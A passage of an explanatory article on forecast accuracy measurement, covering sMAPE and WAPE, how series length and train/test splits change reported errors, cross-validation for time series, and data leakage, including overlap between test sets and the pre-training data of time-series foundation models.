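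When all the actual values and forecasts are positive, the versions differ only by a constant factor. With negative numbers, they can differ in size and sign. Armstrong gave the range of his measure as 0 to 200, but it has no upper or lower limit. The M3 data were all positive, but some of the forecasts were negative, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the versions.

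Goodwin and Lawton raised a more basic objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999). For a fixed actual value, sMAPE treats equal errors differently depending on their direction. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have a percentage error of 10%, but their sMAPEs are 10.5% and 9.5%. The gap widens as the error grows. Forecasts of 50 and 150 have sMAPEs of 67% and 40%.

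sMAPE can therefore favor high forecasts where MAPE favors low ones. For the die, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is 4, which is above the average roll. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this may suit a user for whom low forecasts are worse than high ones. Zeros remain a problem, because when the actual value is zero, every positive forecast has an sMAPE of 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000.

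Researchers have continued to propose new versions of MAPE. In a 2025 special feature in the journal Foresight, Smyl proposed a variant for series with many zeros. Kolassa replied by calling for simulations to establish how any such measure behaves in different situations. Hyndman prefers the original MAPE where it makes sense, and otherwise a measure that scales errors by those of a naive forecast.

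Tofallis proposes measuring error as the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 have errors of equal size, because one is half the actual value and the other is double. The geometric mean of the outcomes minimizes the average squared logarithm. In Kolassa's lognormal example, the geometric mean is 2.72, well above the best forecast under MAPE but still below the arithmetic mean.

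### WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), also called wMAPE, pools the errors before dividing:

WAPE = 100 × (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / (|y₁| + |y₂| + … + |yₙ|)

For positive data, WAPE is the MAE divided by the mean actual value. In the four-point example, the absolute errors add up to 55 and the actual values to 500, so WAPE is 11.0%, compared with a MAPE of 10.4%. WAPE is higher because it weights each percentage error by the actual value, and the largest percentage error, 15%, belongs to the largest actual value, 200.

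The difference between MAPE and WAPE depends on which actual values have the larger errors. Suppose the forecasts for the last two values had missed by 30 and 10 instead of 10 and 30. WAPE, MAE and RMSE would not change, but MAPE would rise to 14.2%, because the error of 30 would be 37.5% of an actual value of 80.

WAPE also works when some actual values are zero. If the third actual value were zero and its forecast were 10, MAPE would be undefined but WAPE would be 55/420, or 13.1%. WAPE is undefined only when every actual value in the test set is zero, which can happen in a short test of a product that rarely sells.

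WAPE has the same denominator for all methods tested on the same data, so it ranks them exactly as MAE does. It avoids MAPE's extra bias towards low forecasts, but it is still lowest, on average, for forecasts of the median. When a company pools many products, those with the largest sales still dominate the result.

WAPE still depends on the level of the series. Adding 1,000 to every value in the four-point example reduces WAPE from 11.0% to 1.2%. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a trend or a sudden shift in level during the test period can distort WAPE. Suppose one series stays at 100 while another climbs steadily from 100 to 300, averaging 200. An error of 10 in the first period, when both series are at 100, adds half as much to the second series' WAPE as to the first's.

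### When MAPE is adequate

The main practical argument for MAPE is that people understand percentages. A manager who has never seen a product's sales figures can make some sense of "8% off on average", but not of an MAE of 15. According to Blue Yonder's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner found that MAPE was the most popular measure in sales and operations planning. Tayman and Swanson (1999), in *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, report that it is also the usual measure for population forecasts. They say it has many desirable properties but argue against using it alone.

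Percentage errors are easy to understand, but they may not be useful for a decision, because costs usually depend on errors in real units. Armstrong and Collopy recommend the median absolute percentage error for comparing methods across many series. A few extreme values cannot dominate the median, and using it reduces the bias towards low forecasts.

MAPE is adequate when the data have a meaningful zero, every actual value is well above it, and an error of a given percentage matters equally at every level. The last condition is most plausible when errors tend to grow with the level of the series. The outcomes should also vary little relative to their level, because the best forecast under MAPE is then close to the median and the mean. For a lognormal outcome with σ = 0.1, a spread of roughly 10%, the best forecast under MAPE is 1% below the median and 1.5% below the mean. With σ = 0.5, it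 is 22% below the median and 31% below the mean. Even when all these conditions hold, a forecast with a MAPE of 1% may be no better than a naive one.

National population totals and the monthly sales of a large company usually meet these conditions. Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software, argues that such cases are becoming rarer because companies now forecast daily sales of each product in each shop. At that level of detail, a shop may sell 1 unit when the forecast was 2, which is an error of 100%.

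## How the length of the series changes the reported error

The length of a series affects the reported error through both the training set and the test set. A longer training set usually improves the forecasts, because the forecaster can estimate a method's parameters more precisely. A longer test set makes the reported error depend less on chance, but it does not improve the forecasts.

### Estimation error

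Suppose a series fluctuates around a constant level μ, and the fluctuations are independent with a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster who does not know μ can forecast the mean of the n training observations. The forecast error is then the next fluctuation minus the error in the estimated mean. These two are independent, so their variances add up. The mean of n independent observations has a variance of σ²/n, which gives:

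E[e²] = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

With n training observations, the expected squared error on new data is σ² + σ²/n. No method can remove the first term. The second is the estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows. With 24 observations, it raises RMSE by only about 2%. On the training set, the expected squared error is lower, at σ²(1 − 1/n).

Estimation error matters more for models with more parameters. A model with a separate mean for each calendar month has 12 parameters, each estimated from n/12 observations, so its expected squared error is σ²(1 + 12/n). For a regression with k coefficients, it is roughly σ²(1 + k/n) if the model is correct and n is much larger than k.

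The table shows the square root of the expected squared error for both models on a monthly series with no seasonal pattern and a σ of 10.

| Training months | One mean, training set | One mean, test set | Twelve means, training set | Twelve means, test set |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 48 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| 120 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

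With one year of data, each monthly mean is last year's value for that month. The model therefore fits the training set perfectly, and its forecasts are the same as the seasonal naive forecasts.

Ignoring a real seasonal pattern can give a lower error on a short series. Let s be the standard deviation of the 12 true monthly means, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of months of data. Using a single mean leaves out the pattern, which adds s² to the expected squared error, while using twelve means adds 11σ²/n in extra estimation error. The seasonal model is better only if s² is greater than 11σ²/n. If σ is 10, s must be above 6.8 with two years of data, but only above 3.0 with ten years.

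### Old data and structural breaks

More data reduces the error only if the old observations still resemble the future. A structural break is a sudden lasting change in a series, such as a jump in sales after a competitor closes. Suppose the level rises by δ and only the last b of the n training observations come after the break. The mean of all n observations is then too low by δ(n − b)/n on average, and the expected squared error is:

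E[e²] = σ²(1 + 1/n) + δ²(n − b)²/n²

If the forecaster uses only the b recent observations, it is σ²(1 + 1/b).

If σ is 10, the level rises from 100 to 130, and there are 12 months of data since the break, the mean of the last 12 months has an RMSE of 10.4. The RMSE rises to 24.7 with the mean of the last 48 months and 28.8 with the mean of the last 120. However, if the level changed by less than about 3.3 units, the mean of all 48 months would have a lower error than the mean of the last 12.

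*Know your time series*, a chapter in Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen's textbook, generally advises against discarding old data. A long history includes more Christmases and more of the market's ups and downs, and some methods can adjust to change. Exponential smoothing, for example, forecasts an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight. The problem in the example comes from giving observations before and after the break equal weight, so a method that adapts can avoid much of it.

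Very long series can be difficult to model even without a sudden break. According to *Forecasting very long time series*, most models are useful approximations for up to about 200 observations, but with much more data their differences from the true process start to show.

### Minimum lengths for seasonal models

*Minimum Sample Size Requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007) gives the fewest observations needed to fit three common types of seasonal model. For exponential smoothing with a trend and seasonality, the minimum is 17 monthly or 9 quarterly observations. The monthly version has 16 numbers to estimate (three smoothing parameters, a starting level, a starting trend and 11 free seasonal values), and the forecaster needs at least one more observation than that.

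With fewer observations than the minimum, the seasonal estimates have infinite margins of error, according to the summary of the same issue of Foresight (2007). Meeting the minimum does not guarantee good estimates. Hyndman and Kostenko stress that the amount of extra data required depends on the noise in the series, and they consider published tables of sample sizes too simple.

Short series also tend to exaggerate seasonality, a problem that Williams discusses in the same issue. If the true seasonal pattern has variance s² and the noise in each monthly observation has variance σ², the monthly means estimated from k years of data have an expected variance of s² + σ²/k. When s equals σ, two years of data overstate the variance of the seasonal pattern by 50% on average. Shrinkage methods reduce this error by pulling the seasonal estimates towards zero. Leonard suggests taking the seasonal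 pattern from similar products or from the total sales of a product group.

In the Hyndsight post *Fitting models to short time series*, Hyndman also rejects the common rule that ARIMA models need at least 30 observations. ARIMA models forecast from past values and past errors, often after replacing the series with its changes from one period to the next. Hyndman applied automatic ARIMA software, which penalises extra parameters, to the 144 M-competition series with fewer than 20 observations. It selected models with at most one parameter for 127 of them.

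### Training length and the ranking of methods

The best method on short series may not be the best on long ones, because flexible models need more data. In 2018, Makridakis and two colleagues found that simple statistical methods forecast better than machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3-Competition. None of those series had more than 144 observations.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether the short series explained this result. They compared five statistical methods with five machine-learning methods on 90 series of 1,000 observations each. They first trained every method on 18 observations and forecast the 19th, then trained on 19 and forecast the 20th, and so on to the end of the series. At each step, they ranked the ten methods by error and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

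The statistical methods ranked better with up to 144 training observations, but the machine-learning methods overtook them as the training set grew. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the two groups were roughly equal on long training sets, except for the seasonal naive method, which did badly. ARIMA had the best average rank over all training lengths at 18 steps ahead, while a rule-based machine-learning method had the best rank at one step ahead.

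The gaps between methods were small. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the top two methods had average ranks of 5.11 and 5.26 out of 10. The test included no neural networks, and the researchers tuned the machine-learning methods less thoroughly than the software tuned the statistical ones. As the training set grew, the forecasts moved to later parts of each series, so the change in error could partly reflect periods that were easier or harder to forecast. This is less of a problem for the rankings, because all ten methods forecast the same values.

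### A simulation with four lengths

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) varied only the length of the history and always tested forecasts of the next 12 values. They compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on many other series. They simulated nine known processes, including simple autoregressions, two seasonal processes, a series with a break, growth that levels off and intermittent demand. For each process, they generated 200 series at each of four training lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in all.

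The main accuracy measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the test MAE by the in-sample MAE of a naive or seasonal naive forecast. For seasonal series with only 24 observations, that denominator is imprecise. The table shows the average MASE on two of the processes. In the first, each value depends partly on the previous one. The second is a monthly seasonal process whose pattern drifts over time.

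| Process and method | 24 | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoregression: naive | 1.65 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| Autoregression: automatic ARIMA | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Seasonal: seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Seasonal: automatic ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Seasonal: automatic exponential smoothing | 3.60 | 1.72 | 2.41 | 1.09 |
| Seasonal: Theta | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 |
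| Seasonal: TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 |

On the autoregression, the error of automatic ARIMA falls by 15% as the series lengthens from 24 to 200 observations. The error of the naive forecast hardly changes, because the method has no parameters to estimate. Part of ARIMA's error on short series comes from having to choose the form of the model. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, the automatic method's errors are 10% to 14% higher than those of a version given the correct form.

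Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing had their largest failures on seasonal series with 24 observations, which is only two yearly cycles. With almost no evidence for a seasonal pattern, the software nearly always chose a non-seasonal model, even when the series came from a seasonal exponential smoothing process. On those series, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. With 48 observations, the MASE of automatic exponential smoothing fell to 0.74.

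The Theta method did badly for a different reason. It estimates one fixed seasonal pattern here from the whole history, so its error on the drifting seasonal process more than doubled between 48 and 200 observations as the older cycles became less relevant. The high MASE of 2.41 for exponential smoothing at 96 observations is mostly a software problem, since a second program gave 1.04.

The results for the series with a break support using methods that adapt. The break came 70% of the way through the history and was ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so a plain average of the history would have missed the new level by about seven standard deviations. Automatic ARIMA had a MASE between 0.80 and 0.93 at all four lengths, which means its average error was smaller than that of one-step naive forecasts on the training data.

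Ebrahim and El-Kotory also tested training length on 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 competition, a successor to M3. They kept the test period and the MASE denominator the same but gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 observations, or the full history, which had a median length of 281. The MASE of automatic ARIMA was 1.18 with 24 observations, 1.02 with 48, 0.98 with 96 and 0.94 with the full history, so most of the improvement came from extending the history from two years to four. Theta's MASE did not improve with more than 96 observations.

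### Sampling error in the test set

Even if a method's accuracy never changes, its RMSE and MAE vary from one test period to the next. The standard error of either measure is its standard deviation over many repeated tests.

For independent normal errors with mean zero, an absolute error has a mean of 0.80σ and a standard deviation of 0.60σ. Averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n, so the relative standard error of MAE is:

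(0.60σ / 0.80σ) / √n ≈ 0.76/√n

A squared error has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ², so the relative standard error of MSE is √(2/n). Taking the square root roughly halves a small relative change, which gives for RMSE:

√(2/n) / 2 ≈ 0.71/√n

With 12 test points, the relative standard errors are about 22% for MAE and 20% for RMSE. With 120 points, they are about 7% and 6%. If a method's long-run RMSE is 10, about 95% of 12-point tests will give an RMSE between 6.1 and 13.9, and about 95% of 120-point tests will give one between 8.7 and 11.3.

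These figures assume that the errors are independent. Forecast errors are often autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring errors tend to be similar. This happens even with the best forecasts when the horizon is longer than one step. For a random walk, the errors of two four-step forecasts from successive origins share three of their four random steps, so their correlation is 0.75.

If the correlation between errors k steps apart is φᵏ, the variance of the MSE grows by a factor of about:

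(1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

If forecast errors follow an AR(1) process with coefficient φ = 0.5, the standard error of RMSE is about 29% higher than it would be with independent errors. At φ = 0.9 it is roughly three times as high, so 120 test points estimate RMSE about as precisely as 13 independent ones. The effect on MAE is similar.

### Rare large errors

Forecast errors with more extreme values than a normal distribution also increase the standard errors, especially for RMSE. For the Laplace distribution, the standard errors are about 1.0/√n for MAE and 1.1/√n for RMSE.

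A short test can also make a method look better than it is, because it usually won't include rare events. For example, if a method is off by 5 units in most months but has an independent 1% chance each month of being off by 100, a short test will usually include none of the 100-unit errors.

| Test length | Chance of no large error | Average MAE over many tests | Average RMSE over many tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
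| 12 months | 89% | 5.95 | 7.8 |
| 120 months | 30% | 5.95 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 5.95 | 11.2 |

Most 12-month tests give an MAE and an RMSE of exactly 5, but the few that include a large error give much higher values. Averaged over many tests, MAE is the same for any test length. Average RMSE rises with test length, although the forecasts are no worse, because the square root reduces the effect of the high values in short tests.

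### How many test points a comparison needs

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, used simulations to find how much larger one method's MSE must be than another's for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The table gives the required ratio for several test lengths.

| Errors | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points | 80 points | 160 points |
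|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent and normal | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Normal, with an autocorrelation of 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.54 | 1.93 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| Independent, with more extreme values | 4.50 | 2.98 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 1.54 |
| Normal, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two methods | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

The last row shows the advantage of testing both methods on the same data. When an unexpected event causes both to miss by similar amounts, much of the random variation cancels out. Even so, Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in MSE, or about 11% in RMSE, typically requires more than 100 test points to be significant.

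One of Ashley's examples compares two models of US wheat consumption over 16 quarters. One model had a 19% lower MSE, and the difference appeared highly significant. However, both models had an unusually large error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the model's MSE was 15% lower, and the difference was no longer clearly significant.

### Comparing a short-series study with a long-series study

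Suppose one study trains a method on 24 months and reports an RMSE of 8 over 12 test months, while another trains a method on 200 months and reports an RMSE of 10 over 120 test months. Both series have the same units, and all forecasts are one step ahead, since forecasting from a single origin would also give the longer test longer horizons. If the errors are independent and normal, the standard errors of the two RMSEs are about 1.6 and 0.6. The difference of 2 is then only slightly larger than its own standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

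A larger difference could be real and still not show that one method is better. The short test might have missed a rare event, the long history might include a break that the method handled badly, or one series might be noisier than the other.

A shorter training set is a plausible reason for a higher error, but the size of the effect depends on the model. Increasing the training set from 24 to about 200 months lowers the expected RMSE by less than 2% if the model estimates a single mean, and by about 16% if it estimates twelve monthly means. A short training set can explain an error at least twice as large if it causes the software to fail to detect the seasonal pattern, as in Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulation.

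Two studies that use series of different lengths can correctly rank the same methods differently, because a flexible method may need more data than the shorter series provide. A forecaster can isolate the effect of training length by shortening the history while keeping the method and the test points the same.

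## How the training and test split changes the reported error

The same method can have very different errors on the same series if the forecaster splits the data differently, because the split determines which period the forecasts cover, their horizons and how much data the method can learn from.

### Forecasting from a single origin

Suppose a series has 120 monthly values. In a single-origin split, also called a holdout, the forecaster fits the method once, to the first 96 months, and then forecasts the last 24, at horizons of 1 to 24 months.

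When the data are split at a single date, called the forecast origin, the error estimates how accurate forecasts from that date are, averaged over the forecast horizons. A single series provides only one forecast at each horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues write that short and long horizons can call for different methods, because recent fluctuations matter most for the next value, while trend and seasonality matter more for distant ones. Forecasting competitions often use a single origin because the organisers can keep the test values secret.

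### Rolling the origin forward

In a rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster uses data up to month 96 to forecast month 97, then data up to month 97 to forecast month 98, and so on through month 120. This gives 24 forecasts at a one-month horizon, or 22 at a three-month horizon. The resulting error is an estimate of accuracy at the chosen horizon when new data arrive between forecasts, as they do in most businesses.

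An expanding window tests a method that keeps all its history, so the training set grows from months 1–96 to months 1–119. A fixed window of 96 months tests a method that always learns from the same amount of recent data. The forecaster drops the oldest month at each step, so the last training set is months 24–119.

The choice between a fixed and an expanding training window matters most after a structural break. Suppose a forecaster predicts each month with the mean of the training window, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the level rises by 30 in month 73. With a fixed window of 24 months, every training set begins after the rise, and the expected RMSE over months 97 to 120 is 10.2. With an expanding window, the 72 months before the rise lower every forecast, and the expected RMSE is 22.6. Without the break, the expanding window would do slightly better than the fixed one, with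 an expected RMSE of 10.0.

When the forecast origin rolls forward, the method may or may not be refitted. In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, Tashman (2000) distinguishes recalibrating a model, which means estimating its coefficients again at each origin, from updating it, which means keeping the old coefficients and only adding the new data as inputs. If a model forecasts 0.7 times the latest value plus a constant, updating replaces the latest value, but recalibrating can also change the 0.7.

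Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at every origin but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally. Two studies that use rolling origins may therefore test their methods under different conditions. For individual series, Tashman recommends rolling origins, recalibration and more than one test period.

### The horizon effect in a random walk

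When the origin is fixed, a longer test set also has longer horizons. Take a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of σ. The naive forecast has an expected squared error of hσ² at horizon h, so the average over horizons 1 to H is:

(σ² + 2σ² + … + Hσ²) / H = σ²(H + 1) / 2

Taking the square root gives an RMSE of σ√((H + 1)/2). The table applies this formula to an 80/20 split, which puts the first 80% of the data in the training set. The MAE column assumes normally distributed steps.

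| Length of series | Test months | RMSE from one origin | MAE from one origin | RMSE of one-step rolling forecasts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 months | 24 | 3.5σ | 2.7σ | σ |
| 240 months | 48 | 4.9σ | 3.7σ | σ |

The RMSE from one origin is 40% higher for the longer series, although the process and the method are the same. The extra training data do not help the naive forecast. One-step rolling forecasts have an RMSE of σ for both series.

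These are long-run values, and a single test can give a result far from them. All the errors from one origin share their early steps, so if the series drifts away from its starting point, most of the forecasts miss in the same direction. With normal steps, the standard deviation of the MSE is about 1.16 times its mean for both 24 and 48 test months. The MSE is therefore only about as precise as one calculated from one and a half independent errors, and extending the test does not improve it. One-step rolling forecasts over 24 months provide 24 independent errors.

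The forecast horizon affects RMSE much less when a series keeps returning to a constant mean. If each value's deviation from the mean is 0.7 times the previous deviation plus a random step with standard deviation σ, the best forecasts from one origin have an RMSE of 1.37σ over 24 months and 1.39σ over 48.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing the horizon before the split. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this in TIME, a benchmark of 98 forecasting tasks. They set each horizon according to how people would use the forecasts, and make the test period long enough to cover complete seasonal cycles. They then divide the test period into non-overlapping windows, each as long as the horizon. With 12-month windows, the random walk has an RMSE of about 2.5σ whether the test period lasts 24 months or 48.

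### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every part of the series for testing. The forecaster first turns the series into rows, each containing one value to forecast and the values just before it. In randomised five-fold cross-validation, the forecaster shuffles the rows into five groups, then fits the method five times, each time leaving out a different group to test it on. Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so each group is a continuous stretch of time.

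Both versions estimate average accuracy over the whole series, and both test some months with models that have trained on later ones. This can turn forecasting into the easier task of filling gaps. In a random walk, a method that knows the months on either side of a missing value can estimate it by their average. The error is:

yₜ − (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₊₁) / 2 = (εₜ − εₜ₊₁) / 2

Its standard deviation is about 0.71σ, although no real forecast can have an expected RMSE below σ.

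Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that standard cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. These models forecast each value only from earlier values, so they cannot use the month after a held-out month to estimate it. If a model misses some of the dependence between months, its errors remain correlated, and cross-validation can understate its forecast error. Forecasters can check for this by testing the errors for autocorrelation. Cross-validation also suits exponential smoothing poorly, because exponential smoothing processes the series in order and usually cannot handle gaps.

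### The disagreement over non-stationary series

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) argued in *Evaluating time series forecasting models* that earlier studies favoured cross-validation because they used stationary series, most of them artificial. Those studies also compared several rounds of cross-validation with only one holdout test.

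Researchers tested 11 ways to split data into training and test sets, using 62 real series, half of them stationary. They used the first 70% of each series to estimate a model's RMSE with each split design. They then refitted the model to that full 70% and measured its actual RMSE on the last 30%. They ranked the designs by how close their estimates came to the actual RMSE.

Randomised cross-validation had the best average rank on the stationary series but was among the worst designs on the non-stationary series. The two best designs there were a single holdout and a repeated holdout, which tests the model from several randomly chosen origins. Over all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while designs that kept the data in time order tended to overestimate it. A cross-validated error in one study can therefore be lower than a holdout error in another even if the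 forecasting methods are equally accurate.

The journal version, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetic (2020), covered 174 real series. It supported blocked cross-validation for stationary series and repeated holdout for non-stationary ones.

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and colleagues object that the models in this research did nothing to handle non-stationarity. Many machine-learning models cannot forecast values outside the range of their training data, so they fail on a series with a strong trend however the forecaster splits the data. Removing the trend, or using month-to-month changes instead of the original values, may make the series stationary enough for cross-validation.

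The two sides mostly agree about stationary series. They disagree about how often forecasters can make real series stationary, which the comparison of designs did not test. Repeated holdout or a rolling origin is safer when the forecaster is unsure, but no design can account for a break that comes after the data end.

Hewamalage and colleagues still recommend cross-validation for short series because it uses the data more efficiently. The 2019 study by Cerqueira and colleagues found little support for this recommendation. Varying the length of their artificial series from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect on how well the designs estimated the error.

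### Calm and turbulent test periods

Moving the split by a few months can change the reported error a lot if it brings an unusual period into the test set. Suppose a method's one-step errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in most months, but 20 during a crisis in months 91–96 of a 120-month series.

| Split | Test months | Crisis months in the test | Expected MAE | RMSE |
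|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80/20 | 97–120 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 75/25 | 91–120 | 6 | 6.4 | 10.0 |

Starting the test period six months earlier doubles RMSE and raises MAE by 60%. Neither split is wrong, but the 80/20 split doesn't measure accuracy in a crisis, and crisis months make up a fifth of the test period in the earlier split.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on data that ended before 2020 and used it to forecast the S&P 500 share index during 2020. The network's MAE was about 217 up to 1 May, a period that included the pandemic crash, and about 108 for the rest of the year.

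A short test period measures forecast error under only one set of conditions, no matter how many rolling origins it uses. It also has a large sampling error, even when conditions are stable. Several test periods from different years give a better estimate of long-run accuracy, and separate results for each period show how much accuracy varies.

### Choosing the split after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several splits and reports the most favourable one can make a useless model look good. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) calculates how often this happens when a researcher compares a simple regression model with a larger one with extra predictors. The standard test checks whether the larger model has a significantly lower MSE on the test set. At the 5% level, it should favour useless predictors in only 5% of cases.

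That rate applies when the researcher fixes the split in advance. If the researcher searches all split points from 10% to 90% of the sample and reports the best result, the rate rises to 15% with one useless predictor and to nearly 22% with five. If the researcher searches only late splits, from 80% to 90% of the sample, the rate is above 10% with one predictor.

False results are most common with late splits, which leave a short test set. Early splits also give the test a better chance of detecting a real improvement. To correct for a full search with one extra predictor, Hansen and Timmermann require the smallest p-value to be below 1.3% instead of 5%. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the predictor is useless.)

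They applied the correction to monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2010. One model used the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. It appeared to beat a constant forecast when the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not when it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which rose above 10% after the correction. A model using the dividend yield had a p-value below 0.1% at its best split and remained significant after the correction.

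This bias can occur even if no one deliberately searches for a favorable split. Hansen and Timmermann point out that if many researchers each try one split, later researchers may copy the splits that gave good results. Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, warn of the same problem when researchers try several training window lengths.

### Leakage before the split

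Leakage occurs when a forecaster fits a method or prepares data using information that was not available at the forecast origin. It can happen even when the test set comes strictly after the training set, because many forecasters prepare the whole series before splitting it.

Smoothing is a simple example. A centred three-month average replaces June's value with the average of May, June and July. If sales in those months are 100, 110 and 120, the smoothed value for June is 110. A model that has this value and the original sales for May and June can calculate July exactly:

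3 × 110 − 100 − 110 = 120

Leakage also occurs if the model sees only smoothed data. Suppose a forecaster smooths a random walk, whose monthly changes have standard deviation σ, with a centered three-month average and tries to forecast the next smoothed value. Without future data, the best possible RMSE is 0.75σ, which is below σ because smoothing makes the target easier to forecast. The naive forecast that repeats the last smoothed value has an RMSE of only 0.58σ, because that value already includes the next month. An average of the current month and the two before it would not leak.

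Decomposing a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder causes a similar problem when the forecaster estimates the pattern from all the data. Suppose each calendar month has its own constant mean and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Forecasting the fifth year with monthly means from the first four gives an expected RMSE of 11.2. Using means from all five years reduces it to 8.9, below the noise level, because each mean includes the value it is used to forecast.

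Normalisation, such as subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, only changes the units if the two numbers are fixed, but it leaks information about the test period if the forecaster calculates them from the whole series. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 200 and the forecaster divides every value by the overall maximum. From a training value of 0.5, one can infer that sales will later double. The leak does no harm in an ordinary linear regression with an intercept, which gives the same forecasts after any such rescaling. It can affect more flexible models, especially those trained on many series whose scaled values fall in the same range.

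The remedy for data leakage is to calculate every average, seasonal pattern and scaling factor from the training set alone, and to recalculate them whenever the forecast origin moves. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn about the time of day when data become available. A model that uses statistics for all of Monday cannot run until midnight. If its users need Tuesday's forecast before they leave work on Monday, the test uses data that would not be available in time.

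### Overlap with pre-training data

Some forecasting models have learned from the test data before the forecaster splits the series. Developers train time-series foundation models, such as TimesFM-3, on huge collections of series so that the models can forecast new ones without further fitting. Splitting a series does not prevent leakage if the training collection included its later values.

Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets used to train or test 22 of these models. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Overlaps are hard to find because researchers rename and rescale datasets. One electricity dataset is part of another with every value divided by 1,000.

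To show the possible effect, Meyer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Aksu and others on a model called Moirai. The experiment compared a version trained without the test data to an earlier version whose training data included 0.1% of the test data. The averages below combine three model sizes.

| Horizon | MAPE without overlap | MAPE with overlap | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
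| Medium | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| Long | 125% | 96% | 29 points |

The average difference was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest, which suggests that larger models memorise more. But overlap may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions were also trained on different collections. The published results give identical figures for two traffic datasets at several horizons, probably because of a copying error. Individual MAPEs range from 33% to 242%, and differences this large would be unlikely on data with a MAPE of 5%.

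Leakage can also come from related series. Meyer and colleagues describe a test by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), who forecast the number of passengers on the Madrid metro with models trained only on other transport data, such as bus and train passengers. The MAE was 439 when the training data ended before the metro test period and 248, or 43% lower, when the training data continued through it, even though neither training set included metro data.

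The effect was smaller in the S&P 500 experiment, where only seven of the 484 training series were share indices from other markets. Extending those seven through 2020 reduced the MAE from about 217 to 190 for the period up to 1 May, but made almost no difference after that.

General-purpose language models may have memorised published values. *Recall Residualisation* (2026) tested five language models on four public benchmarks and removed the part of their apparent skill that direct recall could explain. Correlations of up to 0.93 with the true values then fell to 0.17 or less. Foundation models given only past numbers were about as accurate as a simple autoregression on the same months, so the study found no sign of such recall in them.

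Meyer and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. The TIME benchmark instead uses 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks rarely or never included. This reduces direct overlap with training data, but a new dataset from 2020 could still resemble other series from that year. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises organisations to run rolling-origin tests on their own data instead of relying on public rankings.

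A pre-trained model can do less well when it is tested on data from after its training period. TimesFM-3's developers report that it is the best pre-trained model on three public benchmarks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested it on 101 macroeconomic series observed after its documented training data and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and the classical methods.

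## How adjustments to the data change the reported error

Forecasters often adjust a series before they model it, for example by removing its seasonal pattern or taking logarithms. If they reverse the adjustment before scoring their forecasts, the error is still in the original units. Scoring against the adjusted data instead measures accuracy on a different target, so the error can change even when the forecasts are equivalent.

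### Adjusting the inputs or the target

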